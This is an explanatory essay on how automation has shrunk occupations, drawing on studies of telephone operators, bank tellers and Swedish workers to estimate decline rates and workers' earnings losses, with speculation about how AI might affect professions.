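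The decline sped up over time. Deming and colleagues report that the office share fell by 12% in the decade to 2012 and by 22% in the decade to 2022. Together with the 2022 share of 6.8%, these figures imply that the share fell by about 1.1% a year from 1980 to 2002, 1.3% a year from 2002 to 2012 and 2.5% a year from 2012 to 2022. At the latest rate, it would halve in 28 years.

In proportion, the recent decline has been about as fast as the earlier ones in farming and blue-collar work. Farming lost 20% to 25% of its share each decade from 1880 to 1980, and blue-collar production jobs have lost about 20% a decade since 1970. Deming and colleagues say that even the recent decline does not quite match the earlier ones, which is true in percentage points because farming was a much larger group to begin with. Farming also kept up its pace for a century, unlike the other groups.

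Office workers' share of employment fell by 46% between 1980 and 2022, but their number fell by only about 15%, or 0.4% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* puts total employment at 99.3 million in 1980 and 158.3 million in 2022. Multiplying these totals by Deming's shares gives about 12.6 million office workers in 1980 and 10.8 million in 2022. These counts are approximate because Deming's shares cover people aged 18 to 64, while the totals cover everyone over 15.

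Headcount fell more slowly than share because the whole workforce grew. An occupation's headcount grows at the rate of its share plus the rate of total employment, and here −1.5% and +1.1% a year add up to −0.4%. Office work's share of American employment fell by nearly half, but its net loss was about 44,000 people a year because the economy added 59 million jobs.

Growth in total employment, which softened past declines in headcount, is slowing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects in *Employment Projections* (2026) that total employment will grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, after growing by 10.9% in the previous decade. Its *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status* shows that 163.0 million people had jobs in the third quarter of 2026, about 700,000 fewer than a year earlier. If total employment grows as projected and an occupation's share falls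 by 1.5% a year, as the office share did, its headcount will fall by about 1.2% a year, three times as fast as office work shrank after 1980. Forecasts that extend past headcount declines into the 2030s without adjusting for slower employment growth will probably understate the declines.

The Bureau projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 4.0% over the decade. That implies their share of employment will fall by about 0.75% a year, half the average rate since 1980. The comparison is rough because the Bureau's office group is wider than Deming's and includes couriers and customer service staff, but the projected decline looks low. The Bureau assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to work if progress is much faster.

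### Rates for single occupations

Broad groups average out fast and slow declines, so the table gives rates for some narrower occupations. The rates for telephone operators, travel agents and data-entry clerks come from ITIF's census counts. Those for secretaries come from household-survey counts in the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. The rates for the two groups of clerks combine Deming and colleagues' shares with total employment. The last column gives the Bureau's household-survey counts for 2025.

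| Occupation | Period | Change in headcount | Annual rate | People in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 2000–2015 | −57% | −5.6% | 26,000 |
| Travel agents | 2000–2015 | −50% | −4.6% | 81,000 |
| Data-entry clerks | 2000–2015 | −41% | −3.5% | 229,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 2004–2024 | −40% | −2.6% | 1,881,000 |
| Front-office staff, including secretaries and typists | 1990–2024 | −48% | −2.0% | 62,000 (typists only) |
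| Financial, billing and information-processing clerks | 1990–2024 | −25% | −0.9% | 1,254,000 (bookkeeping clerks only) |

The starting years depend on which counts are available, so they are not always peak years. A rate measured from a year after the peak omits the early part of the decline, which may have been slower or faster.

The number of telephone operators fell fastest, and by 2000 few were left of what had been a much larger occupation. Travel agents are more instructive because there were still 180,000 of them in 2000 and just over 90,000 by 2015. Online booking let customers do the central task themselves, without the agent's employer having to buy or reorganise anything. Secretaries and bookkeepers worked inside organisations that had to change their routines first, and their jobs covered a wider mix of tasks. Occupations probably shrink fastest when customers can bypass them,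 though six rows of data are too few to establish that. No law reserved travel agents' work to them, so customers could buy tickets directly, but a client who wants an audit opinion still has to go to a licensed auditor.

The decline of travel agents then slowed. The 2025 count of 81,000 suggests a fall of roughly 1% a year since 2015, though it comes from a different survey. ITIF found more travel agents in 2015 than in 2010, perhaps because people were travelling more. Office work, by contrast, declined faster over time. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the first decade's rate will continue.

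These rates also leave out the wait before a decline begins. ITIF's clearest example is a manual occupation, lift operators. Otis developed the self-service lift in the 1920s, yet the number of American lift operators kept rising and reached 114,473 in 1950. By 1990 the occupation had almost disappeared. The employment figures in 1945 would have given no sign that the machine mattered, and a rate calculated from the 1950s onwards would have left out the quarter-century of delay. For AI, the table bears only on how fast an occupation might shrink once a decline begins, not on how long the delay might last.

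Even the faster declines need not involve dismissals. The Bureau projects about 358,300 openings a year for secretaries and administrative assistants in the decade to 2034, almost all to replace people who retire or change occupation. That is roughly 10% of the occupation's 3.45 million jobs, so the occupation could shrink by 2.6% a year if employers filled about three vacancies in four.

### What can go wrong with the counts

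Official counts of an occupation can differ widely. The household survey found 2.1 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2024, while the Bureau's projections programme counted 3.45 million jobs in the same year. For medical secretaries, the programme counted 850,000 jobs in 2024, while the household survey found only 103,000 people in 2025. That eightfold gap is too large to be explained by people holding two jobs. Many people whom hospitals employ as medical secretaries presumably describe their work to the survey as something else, perhaps reception work.

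Any rate of decline depends on which sources are compared. The household survey found about 3.5 million secretaries in 2004, so comparing that figure with the programme's 3.45 million would show almost no decline in twenty years. Using the household survey for both years shows a fall of 40%. Even within the household survey, the count dropped sharply from 2.1 million in 2024 to 1.88 million in 2025. The Bureau cautions that the 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with other years, partly because a government shutdown prevented it from collecting data that October.

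Census categories have changed too. Before 1910 the census put all office workers under "clerks and copyists", and the word "secretary" did not appear in its list until 1940. Deming and colleagues built a conversion between the old and new codes. It works reasonably well for 20 broad groups but would be much less reliable for a single job title.

A worker's title can also change when the work barely does. This is a particular problem for computer programmers, who often appear in lists of declining occupations. The household survey counted 381,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers in 2025, and an employer can move a job from one category to the other by rewriting the advertisement. The number of programmers could therefore fall sharply while the number of people who write software rises. The boundary between journalists (86,000 in 2025) and writers and authors (234,000) is similarly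 loose. Drafters (118,000) and insurance underwriters (142,000) are few enough that a modest change in classification could alter the trend.

Job renaming also affects the figures for office work. Between 2013 and 2023, the United States gained four million managers and 3.5 million business and financial workers, while the number of secretaries fell by nearly half a million. Deming and colleagues accept that some of the new managers are office supervisors with better titles. But about two-thirds of managers and business staff have a four-year degree, compared with less than a third of sales and administrative workers. Most of the growth was therefore probably a real change in who firms employed, and it does little to help secretaries without a degree.

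Finally, the counts show that an occupation shrank but not why. Employers moved some clerical and routine programming work abroad. Recessions also reduce employment. Total employment fell from 146.0 million in 2007 to 139.1 million in 2010, so a rate of change measured between those years combines the effects of software and the financial crisis. Clerical work grew in the 1950s and 1960s partly because many women were entering paid work. Michael Handel adds, in an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that a single title can cover jobs with very different prospects. Software may replace accountants who mainly prepare tax filings and leave other accountants unaffected, and the statistics would show only a modest fall for accountants as a whole.

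## Company histories: why telephone operators and bank tellers lasted so long

Employers kept telephone operators and bank tellers for decades after machines could do their main task. Economists' detailed studies of how telephone companies and banks adopted those machines help explain why.

### Ninety years to replace the switchboard

Operators connected early telephone calls by hand. A light came on at the local exchange, an operator asked whom the caller wanted, and she plugged a wire into a switchboard to join the two lines. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this, supposedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and kept redirecting his calls. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina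 Island in California, in June 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspaper reports and census records to work out why the conversion took so long.

At first, automatic equipment was not good enough to replace telephone operators. AT&T tested it in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Operators were fast and accurate, and at busy times one could take 200 to 300 calls an hour. Machines took roughly another decade to match their speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T's head office began recommending dial service for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators.

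AT&T wanted switching machines because large networks were becoming too complicated for people to run. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. In a big city, operators had to learn more exchange names and pass more calls to one another, and AT&T's need for operators grew faster than its network. One manager wrote in 1930 that if growth continued, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

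By then AT&T had built its whole business around operators, so replacing them meant changing almost everything else:

- **Operators' other duties.** The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who had the wrong number or an emergency. AT&T had to find another way to do each of these things.
- **Telephone numbers.** Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial could send only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers on the dial, so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. Customers then needed new telephones and new directories.
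- **Customers' habits.** People had to learn to dial, and some were annoyed at having to do it themselves. The company taught them through newspapers, radio, cinema previews and demonstrations in person.
- **The exchanges.** Engineers rewired each building or put up a new one, and designed equipment to pass calls between dial and manual exchanges. Managers hired temporary operators for the months before the change and mechanics for the years after it.
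- **Prices.** Dial service replaced wages with spending on equipment, which changed the company's costs. Regulators had to approve any new prices, while newspapers reported the job losses and Congress held hearings on them.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such links can block automation. Each of a company's activities, such as billing, combines its own task with one that all the activities share, connecting calls. Automating either task cuts the activity's cost by α/2, and using the same kind of technology for both, manual or automatic, saves β. Leaving aside the price of the machines, an activity costs 1 − β if both tasks are manual, 1 − α/2 if the company automates only call connection, and 1 − α − β if it automates both.

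If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, automating call connection alone raises the company's costs from 0.80 to 0.85, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator at that task. Automating everything cuts costs to 0.50, but the company then has to buy machines for every task. The model assumes that matching technologies save money, so it shows how interdependence could delay automation, but not how much of AT&T's delay it caused.

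Connecting calls was hard to automate because so many other parts of AT&T depended on how it was done. This obstacle differs from the strong bundle described by Garicano, Li and Wu, in which the tasks in one worker's job are hard to separate. Feigenbaum and Gross considered and rejected a strong bundle as the explanation for the delay, because AT&T gave the operators' other duties to other staff fairly easily once it had the machines. An occupation can therefore last a long time even when its tasks are easy to separate.

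### Why the last exchanges took until 1978

Interdependence helps to explain the 30 years before Norfolk, but the 59 years after it had more to do with the size of towns. If the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections, it is roughly proportional to *Q*², where *Q* is the number of subscribers, and so is the saving from making each connection more cheaply. A city with ten times as many subscribers as a town would save about a hundred times as much.

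Larger cities generally got dial service first, which fits this explanation. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940. The Depression and wartime limits on copper slowed the change, but it took so long to finish mainly because so many Americans lived in small places such as Santa Catalina, which had only about 2,000 people when it switched.

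Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because some small rural exchanges were among the first to use Strowger's machine. They belonged to independent companies that found it hard to staff a switchboard all night. These companies also had much less existing business to reorganise than AT&T, which may have made it easier to decide to automate.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, and Conversable Economist raises the question of whether it would have automated faster with competitors. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged investment in equipment, because AT&T could use the expense to justify higher prices. They add that other countries took just as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so we can learn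 little from the comparison about the effect of competition.

When a city of up to 100,000 people changed to dial, the number of operators there fell sharply. Feigenbaum and Gross put the fall at nearly 50%, although their estimate is in logarithms and converts to about 36%. Either figure is well short of the 70% to 80% that AT&T's engineers had expected, partly because long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies still needed operators. The companies took on more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, but their total employment in these cities still fell. (The operators who lost their jobs generally did worse than the young women who would have followed them, as their career records show.)

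Nationally, growth in telephone use more than offset these losses. Americans made 54% more calls in 1937 than in 1917, while telephone companies employed 23% fewer women per million calls. As a result, the number of women they employed, most of them operators, rose by 19%. In 1950, more than 30 years after Norfolk, the companies still employed about 350,000 operators.

### Cash machines and the growth of bank branches

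The same multiplication explains why automated teller machines (ATMs) did not eliminate bank tellers. Chemical Bank installed the first ATM in the United States in 1969. There were about 100,000 machines in 1990 and 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, an essay on his own site, puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter, which gave banks a strong reason to replace tellers.

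The number of tellers nevertheless held up. In Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, the economist James Bessen explains that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, a fall of 35%. Over the same period, the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The number of urban tellers is branches multiplied by tellers per branch:

1.43 × (13 / 20) = 0.93

These figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell by about 7%. Banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the number level, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. According to Bessen, the national total did not fall. The difference may come from tellers outside the urban markets he describes, or from changes in average branch size that don't show up in two rounded figures.

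Bessen argues that ATMs caused much of the growth in branches. A branch that needs fewer tellers is cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches to compete for customers. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services, which made them more useful to the bank. Automating part of a product's production can leave as many people producing it as before if customers want much more of it when it becomes cheaper.

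However, deregulation gave banks another reason to open branches. The economist David Autor mentions it in a passage that Oks quotes, and Conversable Economist notes that many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s. If banks would have opened all the new branches anyway, the number of urban tellers would have risen by 43% without ATMs. It actually fell by 7%, so in that case ATMs reduced it by 35%. If ATMs caused all the new branches, they reduced it by only 7%. The true reduction is probably somewhere in between, but the teller count alone can't show where. A stable headcount is therefore weak evidence that a machine displaced nobody, since something else may have been pushing the number up.

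Bessen thinks tellers are more typical than exceptional. His working paper *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2015) gives other examples. Barcode scanners cut checkout times by 18% to 19%, yet the number of cashiers grew. Legal support jobs, including paralegals, grew by 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013, although software was taking over much of the searching of documents for lawsuits. In the nineteenth century, machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, and the number of weavers still rose. With so little labour per yard, sales had to grow fifty-fold just to keep employment level. Cloth was expensive enough at first for sales to grow that much, but few services have so much unmet demand.

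The paper also tests the idea across American occupations from 1980 to 2013. Occupations that used computers more grew faster, by about 0.9% a year at the average level of use. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Some of the growth in computer-using jobs therefore came at the expense of other jobs in the same industry. The link between an occupation's computer use and its growth is a correlation, and employers may buy more computers for work that is already growing.

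### Mobile banking and the fall in tellers

Bessen published his account in 2015, when the number of tellers had already been falling for several years. Oks argues that the iPhone caused this fall, not ATMs. A customer who used an ATM was still using a bank built around branches, so the bank could find other work for its tellers. Once customers could pay, check their balance and deposit cheques on their phones, many had no reason to visit a branch. Banks closed branches and eliminated the tellers' jobs there. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

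Oks reports that the number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. These figures match FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, but they leave out part-time tellers, who were a large part of the occupation. The Bureau's survey of employers includes part-time tellers, and its results are in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and the later editions for May 2004, May 2007 and May 2011. The table compares the two counts. Its employer figures for 2010 and 2025 come from the Bureau's projections programme and may differ slightly from the survey's.

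| Year | All tellers, from employers | Full-time tellers, from households |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2004 | 552,860 | 301,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

Oks is right that the number of tellers fell a long way. From 2010 to 2025 it fell by 39% on the wider count and 45% on the narrower one. That is 3.3% to 4.0% a year, about as fast as the number of data-entry clerks fell between 2000 and 2015. Small changes in either series mean little, since the employer survey found 21,000 more tellers in November 2004 than it had in May.

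The timing is less clear than Oks suggests. He rules out the 2008 financial crisis as a cause because there were about as many full-time tellers in 2010 as in 2007. On the wider count, the number of tellers had already fallen by nearly 50,000 by 2010, when few people banked by phone. Full-time tellers also fell by 52,000 from 2020 to 2021, about a third of the decline since 2010. The pandemic presumably led many customers to start banking by phone sooner than they would have otherwise. The number of full-time tellers has risen by 20,000 since 2023, which Oks does not mention.

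Branch closures explain only part of the fall in teller numbers. According to Oks, the number of commercial bank branches per person has dropped by nearly 30% since 2009. The population grew by about a tenth over that time, so the number of branches fell by roughly 22%. If the number of tellers fell by 39%, the average branch has about a fifth fewer tellers, and closures account for about half of the decline. This calculation is rough, partly because only the teller count includes credit unions.

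Staffing inside branches also seems to have fallen before the number of branches did. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* reports slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, but the number of full-time tellers fell by well over a quarter in that decade. Mobile banking could still be the cause, because a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers, but better cash machines could have had the same effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the loss of branches to online banking, and expects video kiosks and more capable ATMs to reduce the number of tellers in each remaining branch.

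The best evidence that phones closed branches comes from the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for much internet use. 3G reached different places at different times, so Jiang, Yu and Zhang could compare places with and without it, and they found that banks' branch networks shrank as it arrived. UCLA Anderson Review, summarising the research, reports that the number of branches fell by 1.4% and that counties with more people under 55 had twice as many closures. Younger people use mobile banking more, so the pattern supports Oks's argument. The effect is small beside a 22% fall, but this comparison misses anything that happened everywhere at once, such as a bank launching a good app and then closing branches across the country.

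Mergers and interest rates also affected the number of branches. The number of insured banks fell from 8,534 in 2007 to 4,336 in 2025, according to the FDIC's *Statistics At A Glance*, and merged banks often have two branches where they need one. *Competition for Deposits Has Slowed Branch Closings, For Now*, by the banking consultancy Curinos, reports that closures slowed to 1.4% in the year to June 2024, the lowest rate in a decade, as higher interest rates made banks reluctant to upset depositors. The FDIC counted more than 76,000 bank offices still open in June 2025.

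Oks is probably right about the main cause of the decline since 2010, although mergers, the pandemic and leaner staffing also contributed. But a forecaster who knew the cause would not have known when the decline would come. In 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected online and mobile banking to reduce the demand for tellers, but projected that their number would grow by 1% by 2020. The Bureau now projects that their number will fall by 13% between 2025 and 2035, or about 1.4% a year, which is less than half the recent rate of decline.

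### Two routes to decline

An occupation can lose its work when a machine takes over a task within a service that otherwise stays the same, as the ATM did in the bank branch. It can also lose its work when someone rebuilds the service so that nobody needs the occupation, as banks did with mobile apps. The number of tellers can be written as

*L* = *T* × *b* × *h*

where *T* is the amount of banking people do, *b* the share of it that goes through a branch, and *h* the teller labour that each unit of branch business needs. An ATM inside a branch lowers *h*. That makes branches cheaper, which can raise *T* and offset some of the loss. Mobile banking lowers *b*, and the extra banking people do on their phones needs no tellers.

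*b* can change a lot. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that 36% of customers banked mainly at a branch in 2007 and 9% did in 2025. If the branch share of transactions fell in the same proportion, total banking would have to quadruple to keep tellers equally busy, even if *h* stayed the same. Travel agents lost work in a similar way.

Oks goes further, concluding that rebuilding a service displaces workers but automating tasks within it rarely does. Lift operators are a counterexample. Passengers still rode the same lift, but the machine took over almost all of the operator's job. Automating a task can end an occupation if its workers have little else to do, or if customers don't want much more of the service when it becomes cheaper. Tellers, by contrast, could turn to selling, and banks wanted more branches.

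The telephone case involved both kinds of change at once, which helps to explain why automation was slow. Strowger's machine took over one task, but AT&T couldn't use it without redesigning telephones, numbers, exchanges and bills, and without getting customers to do part of the operator's job. The two kinds of change often happen together. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction between "point solutions", which fit into an existing organisation, and "system solutions", which need a new one, and they count the automation of bank telling among the changes that altered how a whole business worked.

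Rebuilding a service can take less time than it took AT&T. The number of full-time tellers halved in the 12 years after 2010. Banks didn't have to supply new telephones, because customers had already bought smartphones for other reasons. New companies such as Revolut could start with an app and no branches, so they had no old system to reorganise. But the change looks much slower when measured from the earlier laws that laid some of the groundwork. Schickling points to the law on electronic signatures passed in 2000, and Brookings to a 2003 act that helped make it possible to deposit a cheque by phone.

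Oks thinks companies are still mostly fitting AI into jobs designed for people. He expects little displacement while that continues, and much more once companies organise themselves around AI. He thinks AI will eventually be able to design the new organisation itself, and this is where the comparison with AT&T is least certain. Much of AT&T's delay came from work that AI might now speed up, such as designing a numbering system, planning each conversion and working out the costs. AI would be less help with the regulators who had to approve new prices, or with customers who preferred to speak to an operator.

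## Career records: what happened to the workers

The number of full-time bank tellers halved in 12 years, but that figure doesn't show how many retired, how many found better jobs and how many took worse ones. To find out, researchers use linked records, which follow the same person through several censuses or years of tax data. They also need a comparison group, because people change jobs or stop working for many reasons unrelated to machines. Economists have used this method to study American telephone operators between the wars and the Swedish workforce since 1985.

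### Operators in cities that changed to dial

AT&T converted its telephone exchanges to dial slowly, so in any decade some cities switched while similar ones kept their operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences in timing to measure how automation affected the women involved. Most of the analysis covers 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, which usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched.

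Following the operators from one census to the next was difficult because most were young women who changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages, to trace 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, or about one in six. They reweighted the sample to make it more representative, because families who research their ancestors aren't typical.

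They then compared the operators with working women of similar age, race and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods. The effect of dial is

effect = (*O*₁ − *N*₁) − (*O*₀ − *N*₀)

where *O* is the share of operators with a given outcome ten years later, such as having a job, and *N* is the same share among their neighbours. The subscript 1 marks cities that changed to dial during the decade, and 0 marks cities that did not. Subtracting the neighbours removes anything that affected all working women in a city, such as a local slump. Subtracting the unconverted cities removes what would have happened to operators anyway as they grew older.

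Most operators would have left the job within ten years even without automation, since AT&T memos put turnover at up to 40% a year. In cities that kept manual service, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be operators a decade later. Dial service reduced this gap by 8 points, or a third. The reduction was 12 to 14 points for operators over 25, who were the most likely to have stayed.

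Operators over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job ten years later. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Dial made operators of all ages who were still working 11 points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Their occupations paid roughly 5% less than they would have without dial. That figure uses the typical pay of women in each occupation in 1940, so it misses pay cuts within an occupation.

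Few operators moved into other telephone work. In a 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, 18 of 78 displaced operators were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 worked in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

### The young women who came later

After a city switched to dial telephone service, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators there fell by 50% to 80%. The change eliminated nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mostly recruited. Because turnover was high, many more than 2% of these women lost the chance to start work as operators. Up to 15% of those born around 1900 may have worked as operators at some point.

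Yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall. Among those working, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Women aged 21 to 25 more often went into secretarial jobs at similar pay. Those aged 16 to 20 more often became waitresses, and the typical pay of the occupations they entered fell by about 2%.

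This is good evidence that most of the would-be operators found other work, but it can't show that all of them did. The estimated change in the employment rate is 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43, and the lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points. Even a fall of the full 0.66 points would be only 1.6 standard errors from the estimate. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no general fall in young women's wages, but couldn't rule out a change of 10% either way.

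Feigenbaum and Gross think employers elsewhere found new uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take patient notes. These new jobs depended on the local economy, and young women's employment did fall after the change to dial in cities that suffered the worst downturns early in the Depression.

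### Swedish workers whose occupations declined

Each city switched to dial almost overnight, whereas most white-collar declines have taken decades. The best evidence on these slower declines comes from Swedish government registers, which record every resident's employment and earnings each year. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022), Edin, Evans and colleagues used these registers to follow 877,324 people who were 25 to 36 and working in 1985. The records run to 2013, before most of these people reached retirement age.

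Edin and colleagues identified declining occupations by comparing the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to hundreds of jobs. They counted an occupation as declining if its American employment had fallen by more than 25%, as it had for typists, drafters and telephone operators. In 1985, 13% of Swedish employees worked in declining occupations. The American categories were finer than the later Swedish ones, which helped to separate typists, whose numbers fell, from secretaries, whose numbers grew over that period.

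Workers in these occupations might have earned less even without the decline, for instance because they had less schooling than other workers. Edin and colleagues therefore controlled for schooling, age, sex, location and pay in 1985. As a check, they compared men's scores on military enlistment tests. Men in declining occupations had scored 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations lower than other men, but the gap largely disappeared with these controls.

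Some declines were also predictable in 1985, and people who enter an occupation that everyone expects to shrink may differ from those who avoid it. The 1986–87 *Handbook* helped here too, because it gave each occupation a forecast, in five grades from declining to growing faster than average. By holding the forecast constant, Edin and colleagues could compare workers whose occupations had the same official outlook, although some of those occupations later shrank badly. What remains is closer to unexpected decline, for which workers could not have prepared. The calculation is a regression:

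*y* = β*D* + γ*x* + δ*w* + ε

Here *y* is a worker's total earnings from 1986 to 2013, and *D* is 1 if the worker's 1985 occupation later declined and 0 if not. The controls are *x*, the worker's characteristics, and *w*, the occupation's characteristics, including its forecast. The coefficient β is the loss associated with decline, and ε is the error term. The table gives the results with only the worker controls and with all the controls, including broad occupation and industry.

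| Outcome for workers who began in declining occupations, compared with others | Controls for the worker only | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, 1986–2013 | About 5% lower | About 2% lower |
| Time in employment, 1986–2013 | About 6 months less | About 2 months less |
| Chance of being in the same occupation in 2013 | 11 points lower | 4.5 points lower |

Over 28 years, workers in the declining occupations lost earnings equal to between one and just over two years of their starting pay. Employment in those occupations ended up roughly a fifth to a third lower, relative to other occupations, than it would otherwise have been. Workers lost only about 1% of their earnings for each 10% by which their occupation's employment fell behind.

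Edin and colleagues regard 5% as an upper limit on the average loss, because their comparison workers probably gained from new technology. This reasoning would fail if people leaving declining occupations crowded into similar ones and lowered pay there. To test for this, Edin and colleagues left out groups of related occupations in which some had declined and others had not. The estimated losses rose only slightly, to between 3% and 6%.

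Losses were much larger than average among workers who were in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985. They lost 8% to 11% of their earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of employment. A simple model of job choice predicts the reverse. In Edin and colleagues' example, the best typists have the most to lose by becoming cashiers, because few of them would be equally good at it, while the worst typists weren't earning much to begin with. To match their findings, Edin and colleagues had to assume that changing jobs is harder for less able workers, for example because they take longer to find a new one.

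### Why the average losses were small

Most of these workers changed occupations. Only 29% of the whole sample were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and the share was lower among those who began in declining occupations. These moves probably also helped the people who stayed, since fewer workers were competing for the remaining jobs.

Declines were also gradual enough for employers to shrink an occupation partly by hiring less and not replacing retirees. With all the controls, Edin and colleagues found no earnings losses in the first five to ten years. Annual losses were largest during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s, which suggests that a slow decline hurts workers most when other employers aren't hiring. Similarly, in the American cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch to dial telephones.

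Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may have softened the losses, but they are unlikely to be the main reason the losses were modest, because Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in the United States, although the American estimates were less precise.

Losses are larger for people who lose a job to technology than for everyone who starts in a declining occupation. Fortune (2026) describes a study by Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs. According to KTVZ, an Oregon television station, they identified occupations that technology had overtaken since 1980 and followed workers in long-running American surveys. Compared with workers displaced from more stable occupations, those displaced from the overtaken ones took about a month longer to find a new job and had an immediate loss of 3% in real earnings. Over the next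 ten years, their earnings grew by 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job. Part of that gap would follow the loss of any job.

### Older and more specialised workers

Older workers fared worse than younger ones in the telephone study, but age mattered less in Sweden. Occupational decline reduced the earnings of Swedes aged 37 to 48 in 1985 by 1.5% to 6%, about the same as for the younger group. They lost slightly more time in employment than the younger group did, about half of it through earlier retirement. Those aged 49 to 60 lost less, probably because many retired before their occupations had shrunk much.

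In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues present evidence that bears more directly on professionals. They compared patent texts with descriptions of job tasks to distinguish technologies that replace workers' tasks from those that make workers more productive, then followed American workers' earnings in administrative records. Technologies that replaced tasks lowered the earnings of exposed workers of all ages and pay levels, in both white-collar and manual work.

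Technologies that made workers more productive raised employment in the affected groups and the earnings of new entrants, but incumbents' earnings fell. The losses were mainly among white-collar, older and higher-paid workers. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to incumbents' skills losing value when the way of doing the job changes. If AI affects law in this way, the number of lawyers could rise while experienced lawyers earn less, because younger colleagues who learned the work with AI could do it equally well.

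The pattern in Sweden was nearly the opposite, with the lowest-paid workers in an occupation losing the most. The two studies measure different things, since Edin and colleagues chose occupations that shrank, while the existing workers in this part of Kogan and colleagues' work were in groups that grew. A profession could plausibly follow either pattern, depending on whether AI reduces demand for its members or changes which of their skills are valuable.

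### Would a lawyer or doctor lose as little?

Workers' losses stay small only if they have other good jobs to move to, and professionals may have fewer of these. A typist could become a general clerk at similar pay, but few other jobs open to a surgeon pay nearly as much as surgery. Accountants are probably better placed, since many businesses outside accountancy firms want their skills. The simple model that failed for Swedish typists might hold for narrow, highly paid specialists, because the best of them would have the most pay to lose.

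Edin and colleagues studied declines that largely spared the most skilled occupations, and they warn that professionals who have invested heavily in specialised skills might lose more. Some professionals may also earn more than their skills would otherwise command, for example because licensing limits competition, and they would lose that premium if they changed occupation.

A profession also has less room to shrink without pushing people out. If its members practise for 35 years on average and its size is steady, just under 3% of them leave each year. Telephone companies lost up to 40% of their operators each year through ordinary turnover. Turnover could easily absorb a decline of 1% a year in either occupation. But if the profession shrank by 3.3% to 4.0% a year, as bank teller employment has since 2010, some members would have to leave early even if all hiring stopped.

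Student debt makes a fall in pay harder to bear. Suppose a young doctor takes home $100,000 a year and repays $20,000 of it. If take-home pay falls by 10% and the repayments stay the same, the money left to live on falls by 12.5%, from $80,000 to $70,000. Loan plans that tie repayments to income would soften this, but they wouldn't make up for the years spent in training.

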